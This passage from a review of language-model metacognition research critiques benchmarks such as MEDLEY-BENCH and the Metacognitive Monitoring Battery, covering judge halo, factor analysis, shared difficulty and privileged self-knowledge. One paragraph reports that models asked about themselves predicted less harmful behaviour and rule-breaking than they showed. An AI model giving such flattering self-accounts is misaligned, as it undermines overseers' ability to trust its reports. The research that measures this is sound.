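| GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 | +19.7 | +10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | +1.5 | +9.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B | +3.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 3 32B | +6.6 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B | +6.2 | +5.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | +14.9 | +24.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −8.6 | −7.9 |

The control and evaluation scores move in the same direction in every row. Both rise in six rows, and control rises more in three of those. Across the 34 models that completed all the items, the two scores correlate at 0.95.

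A different version of the claim, in which "control" means what models do with their confidence under pressure, has some support. The program's scores don't grow with size in the GPT series, where social robustness goes from 60.1 to 55.9, 58.6 and 57.2. But this version compares judges' ratings of evaluation with a program's measure of control, so the method differs as well as the ability.

### Strengths relative to a model's own average

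Abtahi and colleagues used ipsative scoring to look for patterns beyond the general factor. For each item, they subtracted the average of a model's ten ratings from its rating on each ability, then averaged the differences for each ability over all items. The average correlation between abilities fell from 0.88 to −0.32, and they concluded that the general factor had masked real specialisation.

Subtraction alone would produce nearly the same number, as it did with Krakauer's residual correlations. Four scores centred on each model's own mean add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. If they have the same variance σ² and an average correlation r, then

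4σ² + 12rσ² = 0, so r = −1/3

The −1/3 is only approximate because Abtahi and colleagues subtracted the mean of ten ratings, not the mean of the four abilities. GPT-4.1's published differences therefore add up to 3.7 instead of 0. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes negative correlations inevitable. Pure noise would also give a correlation of about −0.33, so their result of −0.32 is little evidence of specialisation.

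The profiles of individual models are better evidence. Monitoring was Claude Haiku 4.5's highest-scoring ability on 75% of items, and related models tend to have similar profiles. The Claude models are relatively strong on monitoring, the GPT-5.4 models on control and the Gemma models on self-regulation. Some of this could come from the judging, since models aren't judged by their own family and so the judges differ between families. That can't explain why GPT-4.1 is strongest on monitoring and GPT-5.4 on control, because the same judges are excluded for both. The profiles may reflect real differences between models, though perhaps in how they write rather than in metacognition.

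Abtahi and colleagues also report that evaluation is the weakest relative ability in all 35 models, and call this a gap between knowing and doing. But in their leaderboard, five models score lower on another ability than on evaluation. The same is true of these models' relative scores, because subtracting the same amount from a model's four scores doesn't change their order. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's relative score is −5.9 for self-regulation and −2.1 for evaluation.

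Evaluation is still below average in almost every model, but this may be because it is scored more strictly. Over the 34 models, the average score is 57.6 for evaluation and between 66 and 70 for each of the other abilities. Human scores on the same items could show whether models are particularly weak at evaluation, but the benchmark has no human baseline. A weakness common to all models also doesn't show whether the abilities are separate, since correlations depend only on how models differ.

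### A judge's halo or noisy scores

The 80% factor comes entirely from judged ratings. The paper doesn't report how the three tiers correlate, so the Pearson correlations below are calculated from its leaderboard scores, first for the 34 models that completed every item and then also including Gemma-3N 4B, which failed on two.

| Pair of tiers | 34 models | 95% interval | With Gemma-3N |
|---|---|---|---|
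| Reflective updating and social robustness | −0.10 | −0.42 to 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reflective updating and articulation | 0.31 | −0.03 to 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Social robustness and articulation | 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.67 | 0.63 |

Scores on the two tiers graded entirely or mostly by a program are unrelated across the 34 models. A first component of all three tiers would explain about 49% of the variance, compared with 33% if the three scores were unrelated. The last column also shows how much one very weak model, which the published component analysis includes, can strengthen positive correlations among the tiers.

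The leaderboard allows a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's test for shared method. Control and evaluation, both rated by judges, correlate at 0.95. Judged control should also agree with social robustness, its nearest equivalent among the program-scored measures, but that correlation is only 0.50. Judged evaluation correlates with social robustness almost as strongly, at 0.47. So how closely two scores agree depends heavily on the scoring method and very little on the ability they are named after.

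One explanation is halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to spread into ratings that should be separate. *Behavioral Metacognition Under Social Pressure* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) states in its software guide that a full run with one judge takes 130 judge calls, one per item. The judge therefore apparently rates all ten dimensions at once, which makes halo more likely. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges rate one criterion at a time in the main runs to avoid halo.

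*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in a preregistered study of 12 language models that graded 2,377 school essays. When a model rated several dimensions in a single call, the ratings shared a common impression. Asking for each dimension in a separate call halved this effect. The study found no credible evidence that the models' halo was worse than that of trained human raters. Halo of this size could inflate the correlations in MEDLEY-BENCH, but it is less clear that it could by itself create a factor that explains 80% of the variance.

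Using three judges doesn't solve the problem if all three prefer the same style of writing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that programs that read only the surface form of texts could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. They conclude that agreement among judges is not evidence of a valid evaluation. Averaging over 130 items doesn't help either, because it evens out random variation in a judge's scores but not a consistent preference for one model's style.

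The other explanation is that the program's scores are too noisy to correlate with anything. One measure of reflective updating is a rank correlation across just five claims, each with one of five confidence levels. Models also differ little on the reflective updating and social robustness tiers, where the standard deviations across the 34 models are 2.3 and 2.2 points, against 9.6 for articulation. The program's measures make up about three quarters of the overall score's weight, but the ranking depends mostly on articulation because it varies so much more. The high correlations of overall scores between subject areas (0.72 to 0.92) are therefore weak evidence that the reflective updating and social robustness scores are reliable.

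Noise would have to be severe to explain the whole gap. Suppose each of the program's tiers has a true correlation of 0.9 with articulation, and articulation has a reliability of 0.95. Given the observed correlations, real differences between models would then account for only about a quarter of the variance in social robustness and about an eighth of the variance in reflective updating. Noise that severe is possible when scores vary so little between models.

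Both explanations are probably partly right, and either one makes the 80% factor poor evidence of a single metacognitive ability. The low correlations between tiers are equally poor evidence of separate abilities until someone measures each tier's reliability. Abtahi and colleagues have published the models' responses, so anyone could do this by scoring the tiers on two halves of the items. Rating a sample of the responses again, with a separate call for each dimension, would show how much of the factor comes from the halo effect.

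### Inverting the majority's view

Abtahi and colleagues further tested how 11 of the models, chosen to cover a range of families, sizes and profiles, respond to pressure. On the 30 items with known answers, they inverted the summary of the majority's view but left the eight analyses unchanged. This should noticeably change a model's score only if the model follows the summary instead of weighing the arguments. The scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by only 0.2 points, while Qwen3-8B gained 7.3 points and Mistral Small 3.1 gained 11.6.

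The paper attributes these gains to the contradiction pushing the models to reason independently. A simpler possibility is that the models copied the inverted summary, which may have pointed to the right answers because the majority was wrong on the key claims in these items. Under either explanation, the two models had been following the majority.

One of the ten judged dimensions from the normal run predicted how much each model's score changed under the inversion. It rates whether a model justifies its revisions by citing arguments or by counting how many analysts agree. Its rank correlation with the change in score was −0.82, so models that cited arguments tended to gain less from the inversion. The correlation was still significant after correcting for testing ten dimensions (p = 0.020), and it stayed between −0.75 and −0.93 when any one model was left out.

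With 11 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.4 to −0.95, and choosing the strongest of ten predictors tends to exaggerate its strength. The finding counts against the idea that judges recorded only a general impression, because the other nine dimensions should then have predicted the changes about equally well. Those nine did not reach significance, but with 11 models a correlation of −0.5 would not have either.

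In another condition, the models saw only two weak analyses instead of eight. Abtahi and colleagues report that no model's score rose in one condition and fell in the other, and suggest that a single ability to judge sources explains both results. But in their table, three of the 11 models' scores moved in opposite directions. Qwen 3.5 397B lost 1.0 point when the summary was inverted and gained 2.6 with two analyses, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-32B rose slightly with the inverted summary and fell with two analyses. Such small changes may be noise, but they don't support the suggestion of a single ability.

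### Evidence from other panels

Apart from a component analysis of eight models in the Metacognitive Probe, the only comparable factor analysis is in *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which covers cognition more broadly. It gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models with up to 141 billion parameters. Programs scored every task, so a common factor could not come from a judge's scoring. Two of the tasks concern metacognition. In one, models answered the French general-knowledge questions from the Grenoble study and rated their confidence. In the other, they decided whether strings of letters followed a hidden grammar and placed a low or high bet on each decision.

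The first component explained 39% of the variance and correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Removing the effect of size from every task reduced that share to 27%. Parallel analysis also kept a second component, but the matching factor was unstable when Hou and colleagues resampled the model families, and it did not correspond to metacognition.

They then checked whether grouping the tasks by ability, with the two metacognition tasks as one group, helped predict scores for model families left out of the analysis. This grouping reduced the prediction error by 3%, but the interval included zero, and 15% of all possible random groupings did at least as well. That small gain depended partly on the two metacognition tasks, which may hint that they have something in common.

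The betting task was too weak to settle whether monitoring and control are separate. Its reliability was 0.52, while every other task's was at least 0.86, and 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet. Gemma3 27B, for example, classified 87% of the strings correctly but bet low every time. When Hou and colleagues varied which letter stood for which bet, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. The bets therefore mostly reflected a preference for a letter, so a low correlation with the confidence task would not be evidence that monitoring and control are separate.

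Even two measures of monitoring gave different results. In the 41 models with enough data, the probabilities of the answer options separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well (an average ROC area of 0.76), while stated confidence barely did (0.57). Within a typical model, the two measures correlated at only 0.16. The result of a factor analysis that includes only one of them could depend on which one it includes.

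*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness, without running a factor analysis. Scores on each of the four varied more between models (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than the overall average did (6.5), and the paper concludes that no single dimension dominates. But an average always varies less than its parts unless the parts correlate perfectly. If the four dimensions vary about equally, these figures imply an average correlation of around 0.5 between them, which is enough for a first component to explain at least 63% of the variance.

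Li and colleagues measured metacognition through calibration, answers to a self-assessment questionnaire, and how accurately models listed the facts they had used to solve a problem. Accuracy in listing facts correlated negatively with the overall score, even though it forms part of that score. This could mean that listing facts is a separate ability. It could also arise because the measure covers only problems that a model solved, so stronger models may have had to list the facts behind harder problems.

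In *MetaLoop*, Petrova, Burden and Wynne used a seven-task benchmark with 12 models and 460 people, and their results are closer to independence. They report that accuracy does not predict metacognitive ability and that only one model combined good calibration with sensible betting. They have announced these findings ahead of the full paper, without a factor analysis. With 12 models, the study can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.73 or more, so it could have missed a substantial link between accuracy and metacognition.

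## The common factor in models' confidence judgements

The 80% factor in MEDLEY-BENCH came from ratings on ten dimensions. Moran and Whiting found a dominant factor in a single kind of judgement, whether a model thinks it can answer a question. Between February and April 2026 they collected these judgements from 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked how much models agree about which questions they can answer, and whether a model that is more confident than another on a question also does better on it.

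Their 4,921 questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, legal contracts, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. For most benchmarks, they withheld helpful material, such as the Wikipedia passage containing the answer or a worked solution. Each model gave a short reason and then said whether it could answer without that help, yes or no. Separately, it tried to answer the question. A second prompt told models that they had answered correctly with the help and asked whether they could have done so without it. The results below come from the first prompt unless stated otherwise.

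### One sense of difficulty, many thresholds

Suppose model A answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to only 30, all of which are among A's 80. The two may rank the questions from easy to hard in the same order, with B using a stricter threshold for answering yes. But the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.33, because they disagree on half the questions.

Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model has a continuous signal of how answerable a question is, that the signal follows a bell curve across questions, and that the model says yes whenever the signal passes a threshold. The model's yes-rate fixes the threshold, h. Researchers then find the correlation ρ between the two hidden signals, Z, that reproduces how often both models say yes:

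P(both say yes) = P(Z_A > h_A and Z_B > h_B), when Z_A and Z_B correlate at ρ

For A and B, ρ is 1, because A says yes to all 30 of the questions that B says yes to. If B had picked its 30 questions at random, about 24 of them would be among A's 80, and ρ would be 0.

Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and extracted the factors. They did the same with right and wrong answers, then scored each question on the main confidence factor and the main performance factor. The last two columns below show how closely the two scores agree, first for all questions and then for contested ones, where 10% to 90% of models respond "yes" and 10% to 90% answer correctly.

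| Benchmark | First confidence factor | Second confidence factor | Confidence and performance, all questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (general knowledge) | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench (contracts) | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
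| SciCode (scientific programming) | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The clearest case is SQuAD, where one factor explains 55% of the variance in confidence and another explains about 68% of the variance in performance. Different models are largely confident about the same questions, and the questions one model gets wrong are largely those the others get wrong.

SQuAD's second confidence factor is also large. In Pareto AI's *LLM Metacognition*, an earlier analysis of 19 models, the same team argues that it is an artefact. They reason that when a model says yes to nearly everything, there are too few disagreements to estimate a correlation well, and the resulting noise collects in a second factor that follows the yes-rate. Consistent with this, loadings on the first factor fall at extreme yes-rates, and a curve fits the decline closely (R² = 0.95). The other check, which shuffled the questions,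 is less convincing because the reported figures conflict. The text gives a second factor of about 25% in the shuffled data, but a caption puts the largest factor at about 2%.

A single scale describes the other benchmarks less well. LegalBench has two factors of nearly equal size, both larger than chance would produce. The pairwise correlations on the mathematics and programming sets are inconsistent with one another, which suggests that the bell-curve assumption fails. Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

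A different method does find a shared sense of difficulty in mathematics. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. They reworded each problem in seven ways and measured how often a model's answers disagreed. This inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.56 and 0.53 on two sets of problems. The average correlation was still 0.49 among problems the model had originally solved, so inconsistency reflects more than whether the model was right. It could still be a kind of self-knowledge, since a model may be less reliable on a hard problem that it happened to solve.

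On SQuAD, confidence and performance correlate at 0.591 over all questions but at 0.230 over contested ones. Moran and Whiting conclude that models recognise very easy and nearly impossible questions, and suggest that they rely on surface cues such as length and vocabulary for the rest. Removing the extremes lowers any correlation, which explains some of the drop, but to explain all of it, the filter would have to shrink the spread of scores on one factor to about a third. On MATH with the second prompt, the correlation barely dropped, from 0.360 over all questions to 0.344 over contested ones. The paper also reports 1,015 contested SQuAD questions but lists only 1,000 questions for the whole benchmark.

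### Agreement about questions and agreement about models

The factor behind this shared sense of difficulty is not the general factor in the layered view, because the two come from different correlations.

| | Looking for a general metacognitive ability | Moran and Whiting's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers correlate | Tests | Models |
| The cases they correlate across | Models | Questions |
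| What one strong factor means | The tests rank the models alike | The models rank the questions alike |

Models' confidence judgements can share a common factor without there being a common factor across tests of metacognition, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose all models rank questions identically, but model A withdraws every low-confidence answer and changes its answer whenever it is challenged, while model B keeps all its answers, even when challenged. Tests of control and of resistance to pressure would then rank the two models in opposite orders. Now suppose developers trained each model on different texts, and some models' confidence reflects the gaps in their own training texts more accurately than others' does. The models' judgements about any set of questions would be nearly unrelated to each other. Yet the models with the most accurate confidence might also be best at withdrawing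 errors and rejecting bad arguments, which would produce one factor across tests.

Tetrachoric correlation also removes the differences between models that a general factor would describe. It treats each model's yes-rate as a threshold and, in the performance analysis, treats each model's accuracy the same way. Moran and Whiting present their performance factor as further evidence for a general factor of capability, but that factor could be just as large if all 20 models were equally accurate.

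A shared sense of difficulty could create a common factor across monitoring tests. If every model's confidence follows the same ranking of questions, a model will look more sensitive on every test the more its errors fall on the questions that most models miss. The scores would agree because they all measure how typical a model's errors are. Researchers could check for this by scoring each model's answers against another model's confidence.

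### When one model is more confident than another

Moran and Whiting ran a related check, which they call pairwise calibration, although it measures sensitivity. If one model says it can answer a question and another says it can't, does the first one do better on that question? For each question, they subtract one model's confidence from the other's, do the same for correctness, and compute a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the two differences. Covariances show what this picks up. With C for confidence and P for performance:

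cov(C_A − C_B, P_A − P_B) = [cov(C_A, P_A) + cov(C_B, P_B)] − [cov(C_A, P_B) + cov(C_B, P_A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence tracks whether its own answers are correct, and the second measures how well it tracks whether the other model's answers are correct. If A's confidence predicts B's errors just as well as A's own, and vice versa, the brackets cancel and the result is zero, however sensitive each model looks by itself.

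The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. For comparison, Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model but kept each judgement paired with its answer. This preserves each model's sensitivity but removes any shared sense of difficulty. The average τ was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on MATH. Most of the models' sensitivity therefore seems to come from what they share.

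Even the small positive values may not reflect self-knowledge. If B fails every question and always says it can't answer, every term containing B is zero. What remains is A's ordinary sensitivity, which may come entirely from the shared sense of difficulty. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, τ fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH.

This test could miss a modest amount of self-knowledge, because subtracting one model's judgement from another's removes what they share but keeps the errors of both, and because each judgement was a single yes or no. The result is still discouraging for a company that sends each question to whichever model is most confident, since it suggests that stated confidence doesn't help to choose between two equally good models.

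The exception on MATH comes from pairs of a reasoning model, trained to work through problems in writing, and a model without that training. The median τ in these pairs was 0.129, while pairs of models of the same type showed no significant effect. In many of the cases behind the high values, the reasoning model had solved the problem when asked only whether it could. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a rule based on signs such as numbered steps, mathematical notation and responses of more than 120 words. They checked a sample by hand but had no labelled examples to test the rule against.

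They exclude such cases because they define self-knowledge as assessing a capability without exercising it. But trying a problem is a legitimate way to estimate whether one's answer will be right, and a user who wants to know whether to trust the answer may not care how the model arrived at its confidence. The method matters more in routing, where the purpose of asking is to avoid an unnecessary attempt.

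Moran and Whiting also asked selected models the same question 20 times and used the share of yes answers as a finer measure of confidence. On SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku's own yes-rate separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a ROC area of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the whole panel's average judgement. The panel did better in six of seven such comparisons, partly because averaging over many models cancels their individual mistakes, while one model tends to repeat its own. A comparison with one other model would be a fairer test of self-knowledge.

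A simple statistical program sometimes did better still. It counted features such as length and hedging words in the question and the model's written reasoning. On the contracts, it reached 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose own yes-rate scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The reasoning text evidently contains information that the final yes or no leaves out. But the program was trained on a record of the model's right and wrong answers, which the model never had.

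### A stable level of confidence

The main difference between models in these data is how often they answer yes. Moran and Whiting compared yes-rates across five sets of judgements and found a median correlation of about 0.5, so a model that judges itself favourably in one set tends to do so in another. People's average confidence is about as consistent between tasks.

The five sets come from only two benchmarks, MATH and SQuAD, and four of the ten comparisons between sets involve different prompts about the same benchmark. With 20 independent models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.5 would run from 0.07 to 0.77. These models aren't independent. Part of the pattern varies by developer, and Google's Gemini models are consistently the most overconfident.

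A model's overall level of confidence doesn't seem to be a by-product of its capability. In the 19-model analysis, average confidence on SQuAD was almost unrelated to average accuracy (p = 0.5). The level of confidence is also distinct from sensitivity. As in people, it can make calibration scores correlate between benchmarks even if no model can detect its own errors.

Pareto AI tested whether one adjustment could reproduce these differences. In Mistral-7B, a small model outside the panel, the team found the direction in the internal activations that separates yes from no answers to the confidence question. By shifting the activations along that direction by different amounts, the team got Mistral's judgements to roughly 80% agreement with those of each of the 19 models. The size of the shift required closely tracked the threshold of the model being matched (R² = 0.78).

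Part of this result is unsurprising, because if a stronger push produces more yes answers, a target with a higher yes-rate will need a stronger push. Two models that each say yes to 80% of questions would also agree on 68% of them by chance. The experiment shows that the level of confidence can shift without retraining, but the post doesn't report whether Mistral's sensitivity changed too.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

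Moran and Whiting's conclusion that models show no individual self-knowledge bears on a wider dispute over whether models have privileged self-knowledge, which is information a model has about itself that an equally informed observer lacks. One way to test for it is to compare a model's predictions about its own performance with a second model's predictions about the same performance. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether Llama would answer academic questions correctly, without showing either model Llama's answers. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

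In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found much the same for behaviour. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine evaluations that included giving in to pushback and breaking rules. Each model saw the test questions and predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions. Its predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking about the model itself. When models were given only a description of the situation, the one consistent effect of asking them about themselves was to lower their predictions of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

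Their results also suggest why self-knowledge is hard to detect in tests of accuracy. When they measured which subjects each model does well in, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. If models do badly in the same subjects, a model with perfect self-knowledge will make nearly the same predictions as one that can predict only how language models perform in general.

Some experiments do support privileged self-knowledge. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether the next number they would give in a sequence is even. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same record of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of it, even though GPT-4o is more capable.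 When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions followed the new behaviour. But models predicted themselves poorly before they were trained to do it, and the ability did not extend to longer outputs such as stories.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself best only because the other model had different training data or learns differently. Its own tests involved no special training. In those tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated judgements about whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. That survey calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

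Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer a partial reconciliation. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using its internal activations before it answers. Across all questions, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. But any two of the three main models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions. On the questions where they differed, a model's own activations predicted its success better than another model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. They gave no advantage in mathematics.

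The factual advantage was small, at about 5% of the distance between the best competing classifier and a perfect one. The selection of questions may also exaggerate it, because whatever in the other model's activations predicts that model's own success gives the wrong prediction on these questions. But the selection could only have this effect if activations carried some information specific to each model. The result is compatible with Moran and Whiting's, because a model's activations may contain a little information about which facts it in particular knows that its yes-or-no statements don't express.

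In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires a second-order computation as well as privileged access. In such a computation, the model represents something about its own internal states instead of merely using them. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result meets the condition of privileged access, but note that a model could produce that result by internally running through its response and reading off the property.

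Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025), in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had altered their activations to insert a concept. They repeated it with open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced the original pattern, but also reported altered activations in many of the prompt-only trials. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish the two. The models may have been detecting that something was unusual without identifying its source.

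Models could still monitor their answers in the behavioural sense, since a shared sense of difficulty can separate right answers from wrong ones without any second-order computation. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient so far, and they expect that developers could train models to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

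## Benchmarks that compare monitoring with control and transfer

Panels of 8 to 20 models are too small to measure correlations well, so several recent benchmark papers argue from individual models instead. If a model seems to recognise its errors but acts on them anyway, these papers conclude that monitoring and control are separate abilities. The strength of this evidence depends on the difficulty of the two tests and the reliability of their scores.

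### What a dissociation proves

A single dissociation may arise because one test is harder than the other. Suppose monitoring and control are one ability, and a model needs 40 units of it to pass the monitoring test and 70 to pass the control test. A model with 55 units would pass only the monitoring test. Fleming and colleagues raised the same possibility for their patients with prefrontal damage.

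A double dissociation, in which model A beats model B on monitoring but B beats A on control, is stronger evidence of separate abilities. If one ability determined both scores without error, the models would rank in the same order on both tests, however hard each test was.

Real scores contain error, and error makes models swap places. If two tests correlate at r across a panel and the scores follow bell curves, the chance that two randomly chosen models swap places is:

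P(swap) = ½ − arcsin(r)/π

Suppose both tests measure exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5. Their scores then correlate at 0.5, and one pair of models in three ranks in opposite orders on the two tests. A panel of 20 models contains 190 pairs, so about 63 of them would look like double dissociations, and the clearest example would be striking. Such an example is convincing only if both differences are larger than their margins of error, or if the reversal happens again with new questions.

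### Judging an answer and asking for help

The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery compares what a model does after it answers with what it does before. Its first five tasks cover learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention and executive functions, the faculties for which Burnell and Kelly invited new tests. In these tasks, the model keeps or withdraws each answer after giving it. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the percentage of wrong answers withdrawn minus the percentage of right answers withdrawn. Cacioli sorts the 20 models into three profiles.

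| Profile | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers, right or wrong | Four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers, right or wrong | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdraw delta of at least 15 points on average | Eight models, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (39) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (32) |

The other six models fit none of the profiles. The boundaries are conventions, and moving them by five percentage points changes the profile of 9 or 10 of the 20 models.

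A high rate of keeping answers is also uninformative when a model is very accurate. Gemini 3 Flash made three errors on the 116 social-cognition questions. If it had withdrawn only those three answers, it would still have kept 97% of its answers. Only the withdraw delta can distinguish such a model from one that keeps every answer. Flash's deltas were near zero, but on the four tasks scored by simple accuracy they are based on about 14 errors in total.

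DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on each of the five tasks, yet the paper gives its accuracy as 100% on four of them. With no errors, it has no withdraw delta on those four. Cacioli suggests that R1's long written reasoning raises enough doubt to make it withdraw answers by default. But Qwen 80B Think also reasons at length and keeps nearly all of its answers.

The sixth task measures what Cacioli calls prospective regulation. Before each of 72 questions, the model chooses to answer directly, ask for a hint, or decline. A direct answer earns full credit if it is right and none if it is wrong, asking for a hint earns half credit, and declining earns a quarter. The main score is the share of questions the model answers directly.

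Across the 20 models, this share correlated with the withdraw delta at 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57. The rank correlation was −0.14, so a few extreme models may account for the positive sign. Cacioli therefore relies mainly on individual models. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 had withdraw deltas of 39 and 28 but answered 98.6% of the questions directly, so Cacioli describes them as monitoring without regulating. Gemma 27B had a delta of only 11 and answered 36% directly, so it counts as regulating with little monitoring. According to Cacioli, Claude Haiku 4.5 does both, with a delta of 32 and requests for a hint on 14% of the questions.

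These examples don't form a double dissociation, because the share of direct answers doesn't measure discrimination. Two models that each answer 80% of the questions directly get the same score, even if one asks for help on exactly the questions it would get wrong and the other asks at random. The share resembles the yes-rates in Moran and Whiting's data, and they think such rates may be a policy that training can reshape. Correlating the share of direct answers with the withdraw delta is like correlating average confidence with sensitivity, and the result could be near zero even if one ability governed both kinds of decision.

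Sonnet's behaviour also looks sensible under the scoring rule. A model with a chance p of being right expects p points from a direct answer, at most 0.5 from a hint and 0.25 from declining, so it should answer directly whenever p is above 0.5. Sonnet's score implies that it got 65 of its 71 direct answers right, and GPT-5.4's implies 60 of 71, so neither model had much reason to ask for help. If Sonnet had asked for a hint on all six questions it got wrong, its score would have risen by only about four percentage points.

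A fairer comparison would use the same kind of score before and after the answer. Researchers could ask every question twice, with and without the option of help. They could then take the rate at which the model seeks help on questions it gets wrong without help, and subtract the rate on questions it gets right. If this prospective delta were unrelated to the withdraw delta across a large panel of models, and both were reliable, that would be good evidence for two abilities.

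### Accuracy and the withdraw delta

Cacioli also reports that the models' accuracy ranking is largely the reverse of their ranking by withdraw delta. GLM-5 ranks first on accuracy and ninth on the delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranks thirteenth on accuracy and second on the delta. But Cacioli also reports a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and the average delta, and describes the two as approximately independent.

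The published ranks fit independence between accuracy and the delta better than an inverse relationship. They cover 12 of the 19 ranked models (the paper leaves out R1), but the rank correlation must lie between −0.27 and 0.04 however the other seven are ordered. A full inversion would give −1. The ranking can look inverted because the four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think are fairly accurate but keep nearly all their answers, which puts them at the bottom on the delta. With only 19 models, a correlation near zero is also compatible with a moderate positive or negative relationship.

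Larger models don't consistently do better or worse. On the metacognition task, the withdraw delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family (17, 22 and 28 points), fell in Alibaba's Qwen family (30, 22 and 11) and stayed level in Gemma. Averaged over five tasks, however, the largest of the three Qwen models has the highest delta, at 31. It is also a specialised coding model, so it differs from the other two in more than size.

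The battery's reliability is hard to judge. Cacioli reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.54 "across the six tracks", meaning the six tasks. Alpha estimates how consistently a set of tests ranks the models, and for six equally correlated tests a value of 0.54 implies an average correlation of about 0.16. Cacioli does not specify whether alpha was calculated from the task scores or the withdraw deltas. An alpha based on task scores would mostly reflect accuracy and would not show whether self-monitoring is consistent across domains. The deltas would be more relevant, but the main measure in the sixth task isn't a delta, and R1 has no deltas on four of the other tasks. The reported alpha probably comes from the task scores, although the scores published for 11 of the models give a higher value, about 0.80.

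Cacioli takes the moderate alpha as a sign that monitoring is partly specific to each domain, and as some reassurance that the choices reflect monitoring and not just a response habit. Alpha is weak evidence for either claim, because noise would also lower it and a consistent habit of keeping answers could raise it.

### Large gaps within one model

Even without a correlation across models, a large gap between two tasks could show that self-knowledge doesn't transfer. Twelve of the battery's 20 models changed profile from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most, with a withdraw delta of 93 points for comparing magnitudes and 8 for learning invented words.

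Sonnet got two of the magnitude task's 88 questions wrong. It withdrew both wrong answers, along with six right ones. On the learning task it made 13 errors and, as the published figures imply, withdrew two. If Sonnet were equally likely to withdraw an error in either task, a contrast this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. This contrast is also the most extreme of many possible ones, so it is weak evidence of a difference between domains. GLM-5's delta of 59 on social cognition also rests on few errors, since it made five and withdrew three.

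A finding from the learning task is more reliable because so many models share it. Six of the task's questions contain a decoy designed to attract a superficial match. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept all six answers and bet on every one. At least five of those 17 are among the eight models with selective sensitivity, which withdraw many of their errors elsewhere but withdrew none of these six. Their self-monitoring may work only when a question looks difficult. That would limit transfer between kinds of error as much as between subjects, and it fits the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting describe.

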